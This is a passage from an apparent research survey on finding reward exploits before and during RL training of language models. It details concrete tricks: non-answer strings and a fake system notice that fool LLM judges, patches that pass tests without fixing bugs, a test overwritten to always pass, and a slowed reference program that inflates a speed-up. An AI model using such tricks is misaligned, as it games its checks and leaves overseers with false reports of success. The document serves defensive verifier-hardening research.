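Here $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model. If $J$ is the predicted reward, the search looks for behaviour that the reward model may wrongly favour. With other choices of $J$, it looks for behaviour that has low predicted reward, is unlike anything in the training data, or makes several copies of the reward model disagree. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model trains on the labels, and the search repeats.

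As in adaptive stress testing, the likelihood term keeps the results realistic. The trajectories can be incomprehensible when $\lambda = 0$ and may be too ordinary to be informative when $\lambda$ is large. In a simple navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

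*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional task where an agent had to collect objects. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents than conventional reinforcement learning. People spent 160 hours providing examples of safe behaviour, mostly to teach the system how the environment worked, and only 10 hours giving feedback on rewards. A tester who already has a working simulator, or whose verifier only needs text, avoids most of that work.

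### Fidelity and cost

All these searches save effort by replacing part of the real system with something easier to run. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, measured how much effort this saved for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. They found a collision in a crude simulator, then looked for a similar one in a detailed simulator. The second search started a few steps before the collision found in the crude simulator and moved its starting point earlier as it succeeded.

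| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps | Detailed steps without the crude search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the third case, the crude search saved 42,050 detailed steps but took 112,000 crude ones, so it saves time only if a crude step takes less than about 38% as long as a detailed one. That condition was easy to meet with Nvidia's driving simulator, where the detailed search took ten hours for 4,060 steps. At that speed, the 265,450 steps of the crude search would have taken about 27 days.

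The crudest simulator, in the last row, saved the largest share of detailed simulation steps, so a simulator can help the search without closely resembling the real system. But Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in the detailed simulator may not exist in the crude one, and that starting from failures found in the crude simulator can make those harder to find.

A search for reward exploits resembles real training more closely when it uses the same starting policy, prompts and learning algorithm, and grades as many answers. This should make it better at predicting which exploits training will find, but it also takes more compute. Ray's generated wrong answers take little compute and involve no policy. Training the Hacker is close to a full training run, and the Auditor has to be trained as well. Beigi and colleagues report about 72 hours of training on eight GPUs, or 576 GPU hours.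 The runs in the *SimHack* data set averaged 28 GPU hours, though with smaller models.

A rough calculation shows when a search is worthwhile. Let $a$ be the chance that an exploit will spoil a training run, $d$ the chance that the search catches it, and $f$ the search's computing time as a fraction of the run's. If a spoiled run wastes only its computing time, the search saves $ad - f$ runs on average. Suppose $a$ is 0.3. A crude search with $d = 0.4$ and $f = 0.01$ saves 0.11 runs, while a faithful one with $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.5$ loses about 0.22. But if the exploit would go unnoticed and do damage equivalent to five runs, the average saving becomes $5ad - f$, which is 0.59 runs for the crude search and 0.93 for the faithful one, so the faithful search is better. None of the studies above measured $d$ for a training reward.

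### Rewarding models for reporting flaws

The training run itself is the most faithful search, and one proposal would use it to find flaws during training. Developers would tell the model that its job includes testing the environment. After each answer, the model would see its score. If the score was higher than the work deserved, the model could file a bug report instead of submitting the answer. A valid report would earn more reward than the exploit, and a false one would be penalized. Developers would then fix the flaw before training continued in that environment. To avoid reinforcing the exploit, they could apply the reward only to the text of the report. The proposal's author has not tested it.

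The main objection is that somebody has to check the reports reliably and with little effort. If 1% of the answers in the first DeepSeek-R1 run had led to a report, people would have had to check more than 50,000 reports. A language model could check them instead, but the policy would then be training against that model and might learn to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

One answer is to require each report to include instructions for using the exploit. A weaker model would follow them on a random sample of tasks, and the report would count only if the model's reward rose sharply. A sharp rise would show that the instructions work, but legitimate advice can raise reward too. A tip to test a program on empty inputs might help a weaker model as much as a trick for fooling the tests. Someone still has to decide whether the instructions describe cheating, which is the oracle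 problem again.

If a model reports that it can read the hidden answers or reach a network that should be closed, ordinary software can check the claim without judging the quality of any work. A report that a language-model judge overrates confident prose is much harder to verify, and the flaw is harder to fix.

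## Cheap searches run on real reward checkers

Most verifiers for text and code return only pass or fail, so their scores cannot guide an optimizer in the way that robustness does.

Software testers have the same difficulty with true/false conditions inside programs, and call it the flag problem. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) examined 23 web services and found that flat regions dominated the search, largely because of true/false conditions. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) describes the usual remedy, replacing the condition with a distance. For the condition $x = y + 10$, a search can minimise $|x - (y + 10)|$. If a piece of text must equal "Hello", the search can count how many letters would have to change.

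The remedy is less useful for finding exploits. If a mathematics checker compares answers with 42, a search that minimises the distance to 42 ends at the correct answer. Counting the tests a program passes has a similar drawback, because the count also rises as the program gets closer to correct.

The search therefore depends mainly on where its candidates come from, and less on how clever the optimizer is. As with random sampling, it needs fewer tries when a larger share of the candidates are exploits. Two sources that take little compute are mutation rules that alter answers in prescribed ways and a language model instructed to cheat.

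### Altering answers by rule

Ray built pairs of checkers, one strict and one with deliberate bugs, for simple arithmetic, tool calls such as sending an email, and short Python functions. Mutation rules produced the test answers. An arithmetic answer might mention the right number but conclude with a wrong one. A tool call might name the wrong tool or give the same field twice. A program might return fixed answers for the visible tests, or print the expected result instead of returning it.

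Over ten random samples of these answers, the buggy checkers had average false-positive rates of 0.83 for arithmetic, 0.87 for tool calls and 0.56 for code. The strict checkers accepted none of the wrong answers.

Ray also added the missing checks one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%. Rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. These figures depend on the order of the checks, since the contradiction check might have caught many of the same answers if it had come first. For tool calls, checking argument values produced the largest drop, from 75% to 37%. For code, ignoring printed output and adding hidden tests together brought the rate from 55% to zero.

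In another experiment, a search drew answers from a fixed pool, and its only feedback was whether the buggy checker accepted them. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. It was this fast mostly because exploits were common in the pool. If 87% of the candidates are wrong answers that the checker accepts, two random draws include at least one about 98% of the time.

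The high rates depend on bugs that Ray planted, and this kind of search can find only the bugs that its rules cover. To test an existing checker, Ray ran 100 arithmetic answers through math-verify, an open-source program from Hugging Face. By the strict checker's standard, 60 were wrong, and math-verify accepted 10 of these. All 10 gave the right value in a sentence but not in the required final-answer format. A developer who cares only about the value might call them correct, so they are weak evidence of a bug.

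Among ordinary answers, math-verify rarely accepts a wrong one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested it and two similar checkers on a reasoning model's answers, using GPT-4o to judge correctness. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. Their main fault was that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average.

A checker can have a noticeable false-positive rate even when 99% of the answers it accepts are correct. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the checker accepts 700 of those correct answers. If it also accepts 7 of the 200 wrong ones, its false-positive rate is 3.5%, but 99% of the accepted answers are still correct. Ordinary answers also rarely contain the patterns that a mutation rule deliberately creates.

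*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. But one answer checker in the review accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, probably because it tolerates a small relative error. A mutation rule that adds one to the answer would expose this bug only if the test problems had answers that large.

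### Ten strings against language-model judges

Even a fixed list of strings can be enough to find exploits in language-model judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted the same ten strings as answers to every question in five benchmarks. The strings included a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". Each judge saw the question and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the string matched that answer.

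On one benchmark of mixed subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted these strings 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. Even one model trained specifically as a verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to 67% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark.

However, the idea for these strings came from a training run that had collapsed. The policy had learned to reply with only an opening such as "Solution", and the judge had rewarded it. A tester without that experience might never have thought to try them.

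Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by training new judges on 20,000 extra answers that they cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new judges rejected the ten strings almost every time, although none of the strings were in the extra training data.

### Attacking test suites with a language model

A language model can write a plausible wrong fix for a real software bug, a task for which simple mutation rules are poorly suited. Rajan audited 49 astropy and Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts a patch as a solution if it passes the project's tests.

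The first attacker was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It received the bug report, the tests that had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and was told not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran the ones the model rated likely to succeed.

Of 127 patches, 25 passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of the 14, the attacker had only reproduced the correct fix. For the other eleven, another model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran them on both the attacker's patches and the reference. Each of the eleven tasks had at least one passing patch that behaved differently from the reference, so Rajan counted 22.4% of tasks as hackable. One patch applied the fix only while the relevant test functions were running. Another forwarded a database's encryption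 settings only for the exact file names in the test.

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs with the same prompt, an average of 57.8%. It exploited 35 tasks at least once. The last column of the table uses a stricter definition, counting a task only if the patch and the reference differ on a case that the bug report describes.

| Attacker | Differs from the reference on any input | Differs on a case in the bug report |
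|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A policy in training would not normally see the reference fix, so the last row is closer to its situation. Without the reference, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches (31%) were correct fixes, compared with only 6 of 141 when the prompt included part of the reference. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. Rajan notes that the attacker may also have memorised fixes from this well-known benchmark.

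*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on command-line tasks. The researchers told three models to find shortcuts, and a language-model judge classified only 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. Counting every successful attack as an exploit would overstate the problem in both studies.

These searches are cheap. The attack with Sonnet 4 cost $1.43 in API fees, or about three cents per task. Rajan puts the total cost of the execution checks on SWE-bench Verified at $14.36, with $10.18 for three attacker runs and $4.18 for the comparison scripts. Running the patches also took a few hours of computing.

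### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows that a test suite can reward a wrong patch, but not how often it does so when nobody asks the agent for one. To measure this, Rajan examined agent runs released with the SWE-smith data set. Of the SWE-smith runs, 5,016 were used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with reference fixes. A language model judged 60 of the 169 differing patches mentioned earlier to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if we count only the patches both models judged wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either did. No person labelled the cases.

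One of the wrong patches recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Another removed a security check from a login service. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged that 5.4% of the sampled patches were wrong but rewarded. These findings don't show whether training reinforces such errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that sampling a model before training gave a good indication of which programming tasks would reward wrong code.

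### The same checker can have very different rates

Rajan's hackability rates of 22.4% and 57.8% come from the same tasks and tests, and they differ because of the attacker. A hackability rate therefore depends on both the reward and the attacker. A developer who reads that 22% of an environment's tasks are hackable needs to know which model attacked them, how many attempts it made and what information it had.

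*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) varied the attacker and the information it received on 102 command-line tasks. Attackers worked either without hints, with descriptions of publicly known exploits, or with the verifier's code. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after an automated repair of the verifiers.

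| Attacker | No hints | Known exploits | Verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% |

Before the repair, the attackers' success rates on these tasks ranged from 23% to 99%. Afterwards, Opus 5 could still fool the verifiers in 63% of attempts if it read their code, but a tester who tried only the known exploits might have concluded that the verifiers were nearly secure.

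An example from Zhong and colleagues shows why access to the verifier's code helps an attacker. The task was to write a faster program for a graphics processor, and the verifier calculated the speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the new program's. An attacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No attacker tried this in 49 attempts without access to the code.

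The oracle also affects the rate. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring rubrics that language models wrote for questions the available evidence could not answer. One question required the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents included no prevention trials. The rubric awarded full marks on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%. An attacker that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such figure scored 36.

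When Qin and colleagues replaced the attacker, Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.5 on 45 difficult questions, the number of exploited rubrics fell only from 16 to 15. They then kept GPT-5.5's answers and changed the oracle, the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The count rose to 34 with GPT-5.6-Sol and to 30 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although all three oracles used the same written criteria.

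Audits of code can disagree with the benchmark's verdict even more. In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each patch that passed a benchmark and writes new tests for requirements the patch may violate. The method keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second model rejects tests for behaviour the task didn't require. This procedure refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks.

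On one of the five, DeepSWE, it refuted 43.5% of passing runs, whereas Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%). The two audits covered different models and runs, but much of the gap may come from how they confirmed errors. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two rounds of review by language models then reduced the 542 to 12. For most of the patches Rajan dropped, at least one reviewer did not consider the patch wrong, and a more lenient rule could have counted many of them as wrong.

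### Repairing a checker without breaking it

Adding a test to reject an exploit found by a search can also penalise correct work. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write such tests and ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. One test required an HTML-encoding function to decode characters instead.

Rajan's language-model judge was often wrong about single tests, and it also overestimated how many repairs worked. In the first version of the repair process, it marked seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but execution confirmed only one. A later version required each new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the exploit, and it produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

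Blocking one exploit may leave others open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat rounds of attack and repair. In each round, one model looks for an exploit, a second changes the verifier to block it, and a third solves the task without exploits to check that the verifier still accepts a legitimate solution. The next round starts with the repaired verifier. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies similar rounds to language-model rubrics before training.

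Zeng and colleagues extended the method by running the verifier in a separate environment, where the agent could not directly alter it. As in the earlier study, the attacking model could read the verifier's code. In one task, the attacker disabled a library function that the verifier used to compare numbers. The repair substituted a new comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too. The next repair put the comparison directly into the test. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another repair.

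Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than collecting many exploits first and repairing once. When Opus 5 could read the code, it still succeeded 83.3% of the time after a single repair based on up to 15 exploits, compared with 63.1% after up to 15 rounds. Models weaker than Opus 5 made the repairs, so a developer may be able to use today's models to make progress against a stronger future policy.

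A verifier can also have a low attack rate because it rejects too many honest solutions, so attack rate alone is not enough to compare verifiers. When Zeng and colleagues left out the checks on honest solutions, Opus 5's success rate as an attacker fell further, to 57.5%, but its success rate at solving the tasks honestly also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%.

### Why a leaderboard cannot validate an audit

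If an audit has correctly identified tasks with weak tests, models that nobody told to cheat should also pass those tasks unusually often. Rajan looked for this pattern in the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run, the average pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

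This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because an attacker can exploit a task only if it can write a patch that passes the tests. Sonnet 5.5 wrote passing patches for 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones, and the gap for those 32 was almost as large, at 27.1 points. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy a task is to pass, honestly or not. When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random selections of equally passable ones, a gap at least as large appeared about 9% of the time.

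The agreement among submissions adds little evidence, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the audit happens to flag several easy tasks, nearly every model will pass the flagged tasks more often than the unflagged ones.

The first version of the audit flagged 14 tasks without comparing the attacker's patches with the reference. The gap was 14.1 points, and 123 of 134 submissions showed it. On three of those tasks, the attacker had only found the correct fix. Removing them reduced the gap to 7.6 points, so the false alarms had made the audit look more accurate. A likely reason is that tasks on which an attacker happens to find the correct fix are also easy for other models.

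The result was clearer for the 29 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in at least two of three runs. The gap for these tasks was 30.9 points, and random selections of equally passable tasks matched it only 1.4% of the time. Rajan regards this as real but modest evidence that weak tests raise scores. The audit had already confirmed the exploits behind it by running the patches.

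## Which exploit a trained policy picks up first

An audit can return dozens of exploits, and a developer who cannot fix them all needs to know which one training will amplify. A search before training identifies that exploit if four conditions hold:

- The reward function pays for the behaviour that the search found.
- The starting policy sometimes produces that behaviour.
- The training rule reinforces it.
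- No rival exploit grows faster.

Searches on verifiers, such as Ray's, submit every candidate to the verifier, so they check directly whether each one earns reward. The other conditions depend on the learner, and so does the reward when it arrives over many steps.

### The robot with a discount factor

The robot described earlier has 40 steps and earns 5 points for each forward step, plus 10 for reaching position 10. The audit's strongest counterexample was to shuttle between 0 and 1. Without discounting, this earns more than going straight to 10, but discounting changes the ranking:

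| Run | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between 0 and 1 | 100 | 83.2 | 25.9 | 13.9 |
| Go straight to 10 | 60 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 23.7 |
| Go to 9, then shuttle between 8 and 9 | 120 | 102.4 | 39.4 | 23.1 |

At γ = 0.9, the strongest counterexample earns less discounted reward than completing the task, so a learner that maximises discounted reward would not prefer it. The learner would still exploit the reward, but by first running to position 9, which earns 5 points on every step instead of every other step, and then shuttling there. Moving to 10 on the last step would raise the value to 39.7, but a policy whose only input is its position cannot time that move. At γ = 0.8, going straight to 10 is best, so the exploit disappears.

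The switch happens at position 9, where the robot can step to 10 and collect 15 points at once, or step back and keep shuttling. With no time limit, shuttling is worth

$$5\gamma + 5\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Setting this equal to 15 gives $3\gamma^2 + \gamma - 3 = 0$, so γ is about 0.85. The robot earns more by shuttling than by finishing once γ exceeds this value. The 40-step limit hardly changes the result.

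The reward code is the same in every column of the table, so auditing the code alone cannot show which column applies. A tester who knows the discount factor can use the discounted return in the audit formula. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 36.5, just above the value of the direct route, shuttling at the start no longer counts as a violation, while shuttling at position 9 still does. But *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the discount factor as a setting practitioners can tune for training, so it may change after the audit.

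Lowering the discount factor isn't always safer. In the boat-race calculation, a lower factor favoured the endless loop because the finish was 100 steps away. The robot at position 9 is one step from the finish, so a lower factor favours finishing. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) rates a reward function by how far the discount factor can fall before the best policy stops being the intended one. The robot's reward fails when the factor rises, so it should be checked for how far the factor can rise instead.

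### What the starting policy already does

A verifier usually gives a language model one reward, at the end of its answer, so discounting matters little. The starting policy matters more, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition among kinds of answer to a prompt, in which a kind that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A real language model gives almost every string some probability, and training on one prompt can change its answers to another, so the practical limit is the number of answers sampled during training.

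*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting policy can matter. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It receives the puzzle and its test in separate files and can edit both. The reward depends almost entirely on whether the test passes. Of eight models trained directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat.

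The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. It overwrote the test so that the test always passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach and never modified the test. An audit of this reward could have found both exploits, but a developer could not have used it to predict which model would use which. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

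EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models trained on deliberately exploitable coding problems were very slow to learn to cheat unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

Very small propensities are difficult to measure. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate a model's propensity to exploit without waiting for exploits to appear. The researchers gave the model the opening words of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit, counted how often the exploit followed, and weighted the result by the probability that the model would have written those words itself. At the earliest checkpoint, this method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while sampling the model directly gave about 3 in 10,000. One reason for the gap was that many early exploits looked accidental. In 35 of 56 exploits from an early checkpoint, the reasoning did not mention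 exploiting anything, so openings that did mention it did not reflect how the model usually arrived at an exploit.

The trend in these estimates predicted which exploits would later become common. But the test involved no reinforcement learning, and it mostly separated models fine-tuned on exploits from models that were not, which is easy. For now, direct sampling seems more reliable for measuring how likely a model is to use an exploit.

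### What the training rule reinforces

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises a model's success rate above that of its reference model, which is usually the model before training. "Success" means whatever the verifier accepts, so the result also covers accepted errors, as Gupta and Joshi note. However, GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so an exploit becomes more common only if the verifier accepts it more often than the policy's average answer.

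Applied to several kinds of answer, the update rule in Rad and colleagues' model changes the weight that the policy gives to kind $i$ roughly in proportion to

$$p_i\,\frac{a_i-\bar a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers of that kind, $a_i$ is the rate at which the verifier accepts them, $\bar a$ is the average acceptance rate over all answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Because $p_i$ multiplies the rest of the expression, training reinforces a common exploit more strongly than a rare one that the verifier accepts equally often.

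This head start can become permanent. In the same model, when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability eventually replaces the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two of its variants will probably concentrate nearly all of a policy's answers to a prompt on one strategy. The paper's experiments concern honest ways of solving a problem, but exploits should compete in much the same way.

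### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this reasoning in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict that the exploit with the highest exposure would take hold first, and they tested the prediction. An exploit's exposure is how often the starting policy writes it (its propensity) times how often the judge accepts it (its false-positive rate). Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

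Their judges were language models that compared an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. The exploits were 14 patterns of non-answer, such as a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", the phrase "Thought process:" and a fake system notice with an instruction for the judge to approve. They measured false-positive rates by submitting a fixed example of each pattern to seven judges on 471 problems. They measured propensity by sampling each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of problems, about 5% as many answers as in one training run.

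The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote these patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers matched one. At 256 answers per training step, that is fewer than 0.03 matches per step, even before the judge rejects any. Lyu and colleagues therefore made the policy more likely to write them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern received every dose once. A pattern could then be common in one policy and rare in another while its false-positive rate stayed the same.

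Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 GRPO steps. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three used a policy fine-tuned without any of the patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers measured how many of the policy's answers were wrong, matched a pattern and fooled the judge. They defined a pattern's onset as the first of two consecutive checks at which its share had risen by at least five percentage points.

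The trained policy picked up an exploit pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it picked up was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five runs it had neither.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated the patterns that took hold from those that didn't. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one. A score that guesses gets 0.5. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, the results were:

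| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

Exposure scores only 0.037 higher than the false-positive rate, probably because most of the comparisons are easy. Many patterns rarely fooled a given judge, and either measure can rule those out. Choosing among the patterns a judge accepts is harder, and there the false-positive rate identified the winning pattern only half the time. On the three held-out judges, exposure scored 0.995 and the false-positive rate 0.979.

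Judge accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which judges the policy would exploit, because the policy tended to exploit the more accurate ones. With four judges, this tendency could be chance, but high accuracy gave little protection.

### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, the 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which made the data very different from ordinary training data. So Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure and one of its two factors ranked in opposite orders. The table shows one run for each pair.

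| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded exploits per step | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| A | Claims that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | none |
| B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| C | Claims that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
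| C | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | none |

For "{" in pair B, exposure is 0.0246 × 0.69, or about 0.017, which gives 4.3 rewarded exploits per step at 256 answers per step. For "Thought process:", exposure is 0.0066 × 0.86, or about 0.0057, which gives 1.5 per step. The policy picked up "{" first. A tester who looked only at the judge would have predicted "Thought process:", because the judge accepts it more often. In pair C, a tester who looked only at the policy would have wrongly predicted the fake system notice.

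Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, along with a range of steps for each onset, and all six onsets fell within their ranges. However, they trained a policy only if the leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next, and they dropped one pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The runs therefore provide little evidence of how well exposure separates exploits that are nearly tied.

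### Hard prompts

Before fine-tuning, the policy had solved the easy problems in five to seven of eight tries and the hard problems in only one or two. No pattern took hold on the easy problems. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, a pattern took hold on the hard set but not the easy one. The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

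One possible explanation is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Early in training, the judges that the policy could fool accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The full difference is larger, because the exploit's failures count too. An exploit that a judge accepts 69% of the time is 47 points above average if the judge accepts 22% of all answers, but only 5 points above if it accepts 64%. By the formula in the previous section on the training rule, the push from each copy of the exploit is about 11 times as strong in the first case.

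When Lyu and colleagues ranked patterns by this formula instead of by exposure, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the formula gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems. The formula also needs the judge's average acceptance rate, which a tester can get from the same samples. A tester who samples the policy only on problems it usually solves could miss the prompts where exploits spread.

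### Patches and takeovers

To simulate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners after the change. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none.

In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the original winner won again, so patching that flaw in the judge would not have helped. In the other two, the rule blocked the original winner, and a different pattern took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had, so patching the leading exploit delayed the problem only briefly.

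The wrong prediction was that the policy would pick up the fake system notice first. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall, so the notice did not spread. The policy instead picked up the claim about advanced algorithms, which ranked third by exposure. Adjusting for the average acceptance rate would have ruled out the notice but still ranked the claim about advanced algorithms second.

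Exposure also does little to predict what happens after the policy adopts its first exploit. In pair B, "Thought process:" reached the threshold ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by the end of the run. Across all the experiments, the policy adopted a second pattern in six runs, each time one with a higher false-positive rate than the first.

This happens because the average acceptance rate changes during training. At the start, most answers are honest attempts at hard problems and the judge rejects most of them, so both exploits are accepted far more often than average and the more common one grows faster. Suppose that "{" later makes up 98% of answers and "Thought process:" the other 2%. The average acceptance rate is then about 69.3%. The judge accepts "{" 69% of the time, which is slightly below average, so its share starts to shrink, while "Thought process:" is accepted 86% of the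 time and grows.

A second exploit can replace the first only if the policy still writes the second pattern. In the pair A run shown in the table, the claim about theorems had the higher false-positive rate, but the policy had stopped writing it and the first exploit stayed. So the condition that no rival grows faster may hold at the start of training and fail later. Exposure better predicts which exploit the policy picks up first, and a high false-positive rate suggests which one may replace it.

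### A judge that failed the tests but not the training

Exposure also helps explain an earlier puzzle. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of their study of answer checkers, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a two-part verifier. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a language-model judge then reconsidered the answers the checker had rejected.

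One of the judges was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In tests outside training, it accepted 5% to 26% of the wrong answers in each of six categories, including gibberish and empty symbols. Those rates are high for a verifier, but the researchers saw no sign that the policy exploited it during training. They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. Among the difficult answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its approvals were more often correct. After about 450 training iterations with the improved judge, the policy began to answer with single symbols such as "{" or long strings of gibberish. The reward surged while the real success rate fell, and training eventually collapsed.

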